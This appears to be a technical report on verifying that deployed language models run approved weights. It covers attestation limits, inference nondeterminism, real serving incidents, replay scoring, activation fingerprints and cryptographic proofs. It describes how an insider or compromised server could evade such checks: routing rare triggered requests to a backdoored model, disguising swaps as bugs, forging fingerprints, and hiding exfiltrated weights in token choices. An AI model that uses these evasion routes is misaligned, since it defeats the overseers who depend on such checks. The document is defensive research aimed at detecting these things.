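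Finally, anyone who can sign with the chip maker's keys can forge a report for any software. Cai and colleagues note that attestation moves trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity. Cohere's *Security Model* adds that some of the firmware is closed source, so customers can confirm its version but cannot inspect it. Relying on the manufacturer is probably still worthwhile as protection against an insider at an AI developer, because few such insiders could obtain keys from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. A skilled attacker with physical access to a server may be able to defeat an enclave, and Intel and AMD have generally responded that their enclaves are not designed to stop physical attacks. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI verification, concludes that attestation alone is probably insufficient against a state that controls the data centre.

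### Whether it can cover a mixed fleet

Large developers use many kinds of chip. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* names NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and several cloud companies among the company's suppliers. Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, only some AI accelerators offer such features. A developer would therefore have to check each type of chip it uses. Chips without a supported mode can still run a model, as Prem, another vendor of confidential AI, says of GPUs, but they cannot supply the same evidence.

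As a fallback for such chips, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the chip to the CPU's enclave and preventing other software from reaching it. They acknowledge that this is "not airtight", partly because data travels to the chip unencrypted.

dm-verity itself does not depend on the type of accelerator, because it runs on the server's CPU. A server whose accelerators had no confidential mode could still check every block as it read the weights, and if its CPU supported enclaves, it could attest that it had done so. A client would then know that the server had read the approved weights, though not that they had reached the accelerators unchanged. One root hash can also serve all the servers that share a copy of a model, because each server checks only the blocks it reads. But copies converted for different chips would need different root hashes.

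In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* described current confidential computing as typically impractical for frontier models whose weights occupy several terabytes of memory. Such a model runs on many chips, and the developer has to protect the connections between them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover. Developers also increasingly save time by copying data directly from one GPU to another, and dm-verity cannot check weights that a GPU receives this way.

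A large developer could realistically begin with models that fit on one server with recent NVIDIA GPUs. Extending the same proof to every chip would probably take years, and until then an insider could serve M from unattested machines. The developer can limit the damage by restricting some requests to attested servers, starting with those from government customers and the company's own AI agents. The client software for those requests must reject any other server, even when the attested ones are busy.

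## Why an honest deployment behaves differently from the evaluated model

An auditor who cannot get proof of which weights a server loaded has to judge the server by its answers. But servers with identical weights often answer the same request differently, and a single server may do so from one minute to the next. Some of this variation comes from rounding, some from settings that operators choose, and some from bugs. Until the auditor knows how much honest servers vary, an odd answer is weak evidence that a server is running M, the insider's unapproved model.

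### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the small numbers make 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

Real chips usually keep more digits than this, but a model adds up thousands of products to compute a single value, so small discrepancies are common.

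The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is, because servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a to d. If the GPU has only that row to add, it splits the work between two of its processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four rows from four requests, both processors are already busy, so each takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each row from left to right. With 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 in the row, the three-digit machine would get 1,010 when the request is alone and 1,000 when it shares a batch with three others.

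Users cannot see or control the batch, so the variation looks random to them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the usual calculations do not depend on which of the GPU's processors finishes first, so the unpredictable finishing order that people often blame is mostly not the cause. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give exactly the same answers.

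*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this on several types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model across chips stayed the same. Two different cards of the same type also matched. Changing the words in other requests in the same batch made no difference, although changing their length can, because it alters the shape of the calculation. The one exception was some code for models quantized to integers, which adds partial results in whatever order they arrive.

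### How one token changes the rest

A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Rounding usually shifts the probabilities too little to matter, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer then continues from different text.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The server always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding, or temperature zero), so there was no deliberate randomness. The model still produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight as "New York City".

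Larger batches can make exact repeats rare. *BlockLock* (2026) reports how often pairs of runs matched when the same request was batched with different requests. For a 4-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, every pair matched at a batch size of one, but only 72.4% matched at two, 43.6% at four and 21.8% at eight. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows and the final answer.

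### Batch-invariant inference

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention operations so that each adds its numbers in the same order at every batch size. With this batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order is slower because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary code and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention routine cut that to 42 seconds.

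Later measurements of the overhead vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 34% after the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, improved the method. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52% for Llama 3 models in SGLang's deterministic mode, and Zhao and colleagues measured up to 74% on larger models. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant code in its V4 models. A developer would have to measure the overhead on its own models and chips.

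Zhao and colleagues found a faster method than batch-invariant code. Their system processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model generates its answers, so the standard fast code always performs the same calculation in the same order. One generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard code, 88.4 with batch-invariant code and 32.6 with their method.

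LLM-42, a system by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, saves money by enforcing exact repetition only for the requests that need it. This is reasonable for debugging but risky for an audit, because if requests that may be checked are marked, an insider can use the approved weights for those and M for everything else.

These methods make answers repeatable only on a single setup. Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee repeatability when the hardware, number format, software version or division across chips changes. A developer that serves a model on three types of chip could make each type repeatable and still get three different answers to the same prompt. Cankaya suggests keeping the ordinary fast code and recording the batch size, which adds one number per step. Anyone replaying an answer on the approved weights can then recreate the server's original conditions.

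### Changes that operators make on purpose

Rounding has a small effect compared with some deliberate changes. Cankaya found that number format affected the results more than GPU type or batch size did, so quantizing the evaluated model will usually change its outputs more than a change in server load will.

Operators can also compress the cache of intermediate results for the text so far by storing it in fewer bits or discarding parts of it. The damage may appear only in long answers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, therefore includes competition mathematics with very long answers in its tests of other companies' services. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that short benchmarks can hide cache bugs and the effects of quantization.

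Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in. When a conversation in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, nearly reaches that limit, the model writes a summary and continues from it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account from the Codex team, reports that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew. An evaluation made up of short tasks would miss this decline because its conversations would never be long enough to need a summary.

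When users reported poor benchmark scores for one Kimi model, Moonshot traced a significant share of them to wrong sampling settings. Its own service now enforces the right ones. Many services also have an effort level, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, and a system prompt that the operator can edit at any time.

Finally, the operator may send a request to a different model. In a personal blog post, *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, Vaughan (2026) reports that ChatGPT moved some subscribers to a smaller model once they had sent 160 messages in three hours. Vaughan says that OpenAI documented the switch in its help pages but did not notify users when it happened. An auditor who sent a few hundred test prompts from one account might therefore have tested two models without knowing it.

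### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. In a comment preserved by Willison (2024), Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of servers all loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software. He could not see "where drift could happen". Users complained again in August 2025, and this time Anthropic found three faults. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes all three to infrastructure and does not mention any change to the weights.

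| Fault | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for a longer context window | 5 August to 4 September, with the fix reaching the last platform by 18 September |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 to 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1; 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
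| Compiler bug | The server sometimes failed to consider the most probable token | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

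The compiler bug was harder to find. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a second bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search gave completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

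Before release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and tried changes on a small group of users. None of this caught the faults in time. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely fell, and the scores were also noisy. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

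InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. A test comparing the approximate search with the exact one at many batch sizes might have caught the compiler bug, but it would not have caught the routing error, since each server could have passed its own tests while receiving requests meant for another. Anthropic promised to use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

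The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some people speculated Anthropic was throttling Claude's answers or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its detailed account of the bugs makes them a convincing explanation for the drop, but users could not check that account.

### Anthropic's product changes in 2026

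The next set of complaints resulted from changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes, which affected Claude Code and two related products between 4 March and 20 April 2026. The API, which other companies use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its evaluations had already shown that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and greatly shortened waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. It told them about the change and made the setting easier to see, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

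On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its choices. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

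Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The last change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so on 16 April Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answers, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

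Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt, and to have more employees use the exact version customers get. An outside auditor also needs to test the version customers get. Anyone who tested Claude only through the API that spring would have found nothing wrong, because the changes were in Claude Code.

### Kimi K2 from different vendors

Many companies sell access to Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2. Moonshot found that these services behaved differently, especially when the model made tool calls, which are requests to use an outside program such as a search engine. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests each vendor with 4,000 requests and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own service.

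Its main score, F1, measures agreement on when to call a tool. Precision (P) is the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall (R) is the share of the official service's tool calls that the vendor also made. F1 is 2PR / (P + R). A separate measure gives the share of tool calls with the correct format.

These are some of the results from 15 November 2025 for the September version of Kimi K2:

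| Service | F1 | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 84% on average when run again | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84% |

The official service's results varied between runs because the tests used sampling settings that allow random variation. Moonshot ran it several times and treated any score above 80% as acceptable for this version. For a newer model, K2 Thinking, the official service averaged only 76% when compared with itself, and Moonshot set the limit at 73%. NovitaAI scored 72.2%, just below the limit. Moonshot does not say how often an honest service would fail at these limits, so a score that close to the limit is not good evidence of a fault.

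A low score also does not show that a vendor altered the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the published model with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and getting 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. The main cause was that vLLM dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn. In other cases, vLLM inserted stray text into the prompt or rejected tool calls whose labels had a slightly different format.

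After repairs, the F1 score rose to 83.6%, almost the same as the official service's agreement with itself. Yet only 76% of the tool calls had the correct format, partly because vLLM, unlike Moonshot's service, did not stop the model from calling tools that the user had not offered. The F1 score alone would not have shown this remaining difference.

### Measuring the honest baseline

Every behavioural test needs to start with the range of results that honest deployments produce. The developer can measure this range by sending the same prompts to servers whose weights it has already verified. The measurements should cover each combination of chip, number format, software version and product that customers use, at both quiet and busy times, because batch size changes with traffic and can affect the outputs.

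Each server configuration needs its own limit on the share of answers that may differ from a stored reference. Suppose 5% to 7% of answers differ on one type of server, and 14% to 18% differ on servers with a 4-bit copy. If the developer set a single limit of 18%, a server of the first type could go from 6% to 17% without causing an alarm. The limit also has to suit the number of tests, since a daily test that wrongly flags 1% of honest servers would produce about 100 false alarms a day in a fleet of 10,000.

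The baseline goes out of date when the software changes. Cankaya measured differences of 1% to 5% in a model's internal values after major updates to the software libraries, with the same weights and hardware. The developer should repeat the baseline measurements before each such update reaches customers. It should also run the test on a few models it has deliberately altered, for example by attaching a small adapter. If their results fall within the range measured for honest deployments, the test cannot detect that kind of change.

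An insider who helps set the baseline could include servers that run M, so that M's answers count as normal. Someone outside the serving team should therefore choose the servers, check their weights and sign the results.

### When a malicious change looks like a bug

The incidents at Anthropic and the Kimi vendors had innocent explanations, and most future ones probably will too, which an insider can exploit. The 2025 routing error affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks before it grew, and it repeatedly affected the same users. If someone had deliberately routed a few chosen customers to M, their complaints would have looked much the same. Engineers who had just found three real bugs might well have attributed the remaining complaints to a fourth bug.

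Even developers who investigate in good faith can fail to find a clear cause. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The Codex team found no single large cause for its users' complaints in autumn 2025. It did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a sampling bug had made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions.

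The Codex team also built a feedback tool that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it. If such a tool also records the digest of the weights and the settings in use, investigators can check for a swap before looking for a bug. They should save this record before anyone restarts or repairs the server, because a restart could replace M with the approved model and remove the evidence.

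## Replaying served outputs on the approved weights

An auditor who has the approved weights can run a served answer back through them and check, token by token, whether they would have produced it. This works for servers with any type of chip, including chips that cannot attest what they loaded. It can also catch changes that an attested loader would miss, such as an adapter attached in memory or serving code that forwards some requests to M, the insider's unapproved model.

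### The replay procedure

1. Record the full input, the output, the sampling settings and the random seed that the server used.
2. Load the approved weights on a separate, trusted machine and check their digest.
3. Run the input and the output through the model together, in one pass.
4. Score each token by how far it falls short of the token that the trusted copy would have picked.
5. Average the scores over many tokens and compare the result with the scores of honest servers.

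A server has to generate an answer one token at a time, but the checker already has the whole answer, so a GPU can process all the positions in a single pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) estimate in *DiFR* that this is often three to five times faster. Replaying 1% of answers would therefore add well under 1% to the GPU time used for serving.

The record should not come from the server being checked. An insider who controls both the server and its log could send M's answer to the customer and log an answer generated by the approved model instead. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a replay system for a similar threat, in which a compromised server smuggles out the weights by hiding them in its answers. The checks run on a separate server that monitors the traffic and has its own isolated hardware and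 software.

Someone other than the server's operator should also choose the seed. An insider who could pick it afterwards might try many seeds until M's answer looked like one the approved model could have given. This would be hopeless for a long answer but might work for a short one.

If the production servers run the 4-bit copy with digest Q, the checker has to replay answers on that copy, because replaying them on the original weights would make legitimate quantization look like a fault. The system prompt should come from the approved settings. If an insider has changed the prompt and the checker replays the changed version, the answer will still match, because the approved weights did produce it.

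### Scoring a token

For each position, the model gives every candidate token a raw score called a logit. With logits ℓ and temperature T, the server should pick token i with probability

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

Many servers do this with Gumbel-Max sampling. They add a random number gᵢ to each ℓᵢ/T and take the token with the highest total. This gives the right probabilities because gᵢ can be written as −ln Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is a random waiting time drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The token with the highest total is then the one with the smallest Eᵢ / exp(ℓᵢ/T), which is itself an exponential waiting time with rate exp(ℓᵢ/T). The chance that token i has the shortest waiting time is its rate divided by the sum of all the tokens' rates, which is p(i).

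Multiplying the totals by T does not change which is highest, so the server picks the token with the largest

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The seed determines every gᵢ. A checker with the same seed can therefore recreate the random numbers exactly, and any remaining difference in z comes from the logits. Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a score called Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference):

score = min(z[t̂] − z[t*], Δmax)

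Here t* is the token the server sent, t̂ is the token the checker would have picked, and Δmax is a cap that keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average. Servers often exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. If the checker's copy would have excluded t*, it gets the maximum score.

Suppose a user asks for something the approved model should refuse, and T is 1. These made-up numbers are for the first token of the answer:

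| Token | Logit | Random number | z | Score if the server sent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't help") | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| "The" | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| "Sure" | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The checker would have picked "I". "The" was nearly tied with "I", so rounding could explain the difference if the server sent "The". Rounding is a much less likely explanation if the server sent "Sure".

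Without the seed, the checker would know only that the approved model starts with "Sure" about 3% of the time, so seeing it once would prove little. A checker can still average how improbable the served tokens were, a measure called cross-entropy, but a cheat can tune that average. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B to 0.89, its average matched that of the full-precision model at 1.0. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

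### What the experiments detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts, about a million tokens for each setup. The honest setups varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the serving program. Each dishonest setup changed one thing, such as the number format or the temperature.

Over 98% of tokens from honest servers exactly matched the checker's. But a slightly altered model often matched on more than 95%, so a checker needs many tokens to tell the two apart.

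AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a test detects altered batches. The curve plots the share of altered batches the test catches against its false-positive rate as the alarm threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, roughly one long answer.

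An operator who checks thousands of servers needs few false alarms, so a stricter version of AUC considers only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

| Change | AUC, 300 tokens | Strict AUC, 300 tokens | AUC, 10,000 tokens | Strict AUC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
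| 4-bit weights | 0.9993 | 0.9768 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit cache of intermediate results | 0.9218 | 0.5866 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.4977 | 0.7688 | 0.4975 |

At the strict standard, 300 tokens are therefore not quite enough even for 4-bit weights, though 1,000 were.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They used temperature zero, so no seed was needed. Groq's answers scored close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older conversation template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could pass this test by serving the right model only at temperature zero.

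Their experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. For one version of it, they propose that the server also record how it produced each token, so the checker can repeat the right calculation.

### Servers with different GPUs

The temperature change in the table was hard to detect because the honest baseline mixed two GPU types. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an H200 GPU and the checker used the same setup, honest tokens had an average score of about 0.00. When the model ran on a single A100, the average rose to 0.02, the same as for an H200 server with the 8-bit cache. A single threshold for both GPU types would therefore miss some small changes on the H200.

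Running the correct weights in a different serving program, from Hugging Face, raised the average to 0.06, which is higher than the 0.05 from 4-bit weights in the original program. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline for this model. They argue that the user has to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

The most reliable remedy is to match the checker's setup to the server's. With the same GPU type, serving program and division of the model across chips, Token-DiFR detected even the small temperature change within a few thousand tokens. A developer that serves a model on three types of chip would then need trusted machines of all three types.

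The way the checker combines the scores also affects which bugs it can detect. One simulated bug made the sampler choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. With mixed GPUs, the average score did not reveal the bug, but Karvonen and colleagues detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens when they counted only the most extreme scores. Calculating several such statistics from the same replay requires almost no extra computation.

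### Fingerprints of internal activations

When the served token matches the checker's, Token-DiFR gives no further evidence about how the server computed it. The server can provide more evidence by recording some of its activations, the values the model computes internally for each token. The checker then compares these with the activations from the replay.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and encodes them compactly as a polynomial. In Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, the server and the checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix. Each multiplies its own activations by that matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers to perhaps eight or 32. The checker then measures the distance between the two results. Random compression roughly preserves distances, so activations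 that differed before usually still differ afterwards.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 using two tokens. It needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. In the hardest case, an 8-bit cache on an A100 checked on an H200, it reached an AUC of 0.999 with 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

Neither method shows that the approved model generated the text. Suppose M generates an answer, and the insider runs it through the approved model and records the activations. The fingerprint will match, because it is a genuine record of the approved model processing M's answer. Rinberg and colleagues call such methods proofs of "reconstructability rather than generation authenticity".

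Karvonen and colleagues point out that a company cheating to save money gains little from this trick, since it still has to run the expensive model. An insider who wants influence isn't trying to save money, and one extra pass per answer takes little additional computation. To catch that insider, the checker needs the seeded token scores, which test whether the approved model would have chosen each token. Activation fingerprints can still help show what went wrong in the calculation.

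Even with seeded scores, the checker has to tolerate near-ties, so an insider has some freedom to choose between them. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much information an attacker could hide in those choices. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector reduced it to less than 0.5% of the original amount. At a terabyte of traffic a day, smuggling out one terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

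### Proofs for a checker without the weights

Replay requires access to the weights, which developers of closed models will not give to customers. A zero-knowledge proof shows that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing them.

To make the proof, the prover rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. The checker then sends random challenges that a prover with false values would almost certainly fail. For example, the sumcheck method can verify a sum of about a million terms in 20 rounds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that checking takes little computation but proving is slow, partly because the prover has to account for every intermediate value.

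Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. From this they estimate about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for each token. But according to Xia and colleagues, the 803-second pass covered 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. A prover that waits for the finished answer can cover all of it in one pass, as a replay does, so the proof would take closer to 13 minutes.

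Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a second system and compares it with FlashProve.

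| System | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Cost relative to normal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens per second | Not stated |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens per second | 72 to 94 times |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 44 tokens per second | 41 to 50 times |

The speeds come from different GPUs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The prover also has to commit to the weights. Each commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

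According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the most probable one after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Sable checks every token, the sampling and the point where the reply ends. However, its proofs leak a little information about the weights, enough to expose a closed model after about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits open models.

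Both systems also produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, not the original. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's at 91% to 93%. A developer that used either system would have to serve the whole-number version, or the proof would cover a model that customers never used. The developer would also have to treat that version as another derived copy, with its own digest and safety tests.

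Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes a way to prove ordinary serving, with random sampling and the usual number formats. The main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, in which the server commits to every intermediate value and reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But checking one path gives little evidence about the rest of the calculation, and it reveals the weights along that path.

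If proving an answer costs 72 times as much as inference, proving 1% of answers would cost about 70% as much as serving all of them. An internal team or an auditor with access to the weights should therefore use replay. Proofs are more useful to customers and regulators without that access, but they depend on the developer to produce them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware ones without the provider's cooperation.

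### A model altered to misbehave rarely

The most dangerous version of M would behave like the approved model on almost every request and misbehave only when a rare trigger appeared. The experiments described above provide little direct evidence about this case. Karvonen and colleagues changed number formats, settings and sampling, all of which affect answers to every kind of request. Even their simulated bugs, which affected only 1% of tokens, occurred at random throughout the answers. Any conclusion about how replay would perform against a rare trigger is therefore an inference from how the scores work.

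Fine-tuning changes the weights, so M's logits will usually differ slightly from the approved model's even when the trigger is absent. Over enough ordinary tokens, this difference might be detectable in the scores. But Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models stayed very close to the originals on ordinary chat, and it is unclear whether a difference that small would exceed the rounding noise. An insider could also remove this evidence by using the approved model for ordinary requests and sending only the triggered ones to M.

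If a trigger makes M agree to something that the approved model would refuse, replay should give a high score to the token where the two answers first differ, such as "Sure" in the example. The evidence could be limited to a handful of tokens, because the ones that follow may look normal. The checker scores each token given the text before it, and once an answer has begun "Sure, here is how", even the approved model may continue in much the same way.

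An average score could easily hide a change that affects only a few tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 499 in the answer score zero, the average is 0.016, lower than the average of 0.02 for an honest A100 server. A checker looking for this kind of change should examine the highest scores individually, with the score cap set high enough to keep them distinct.

Matching the hardware matters more here. On matched H200s, only about one honest token in 100,000 scored above 2.4, so a score of 8 would be unusual. For answers from the single A100, one in 10,000 scored above 6.5 and one in 100,000 above 9.1. An honest server of that type would therefore produce a score of 8 or higher somewhere between once in 20 and once in 200 answers of 500 tokens. These figures leave out tokens that the checker's copy would have excluded before sampling. Honest servers produce those too, at a rate of about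 one in 10,000 on matched hardware. A high score is therefore a reason to look more closely. The checker can use the approved weights to generate an answer from that point with the same seed, and compare the two texts.

These checks work only if the developer replays a request that M answered. If the developer replays one request in 1,000 at random, an insider who needs M for only 20 requests has a 98% chance of escaping every check. An insider who knows in advance which requests the developer will replay has an even better chance, so the developer should choose them after the server has answered.

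Keeping the records improves the developer's chances because, if a customer reports a strange answer, the developer can replay it even months after the insider has removed M. This requires storing the conversation and its seed for that long, which may conflict with the developer's privacy promises to users.

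## Testing a model from outside through its API

Replay needs the served conversation, the random seed and the approved weights, and a customer normally has at most the conversation. A customer can still send prompts through the API, collect the answers and look for statistical signs of a different model. The provider does not have to cooperate or even know about the test. But without the seed, a single answer proves little, so the customer needs many.

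The tester also needs reference answers to compare with the service's answers. For an open model, anyone can generate as many as they like by running the published weights. For a closed model, the people who evaluated the approved checkpoint could save some of its answers and sign a claim containing their digest, so that an auditor could use them later. An ordinary customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the saved answers, and can only compare today's answers with earlier ones from the same service. This can show that the service has changed, but not that it ever matched the approved checkpoint, because M, the insider's unapproved model, may have been answering since the first day.

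### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the reference model and to the service, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, starts from a simple measure of similarity: the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If S is the average similarity over pairs of answers, then

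D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. A reference answer matches a service answer in 0.5 positions on average, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the same model had produced both sets, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

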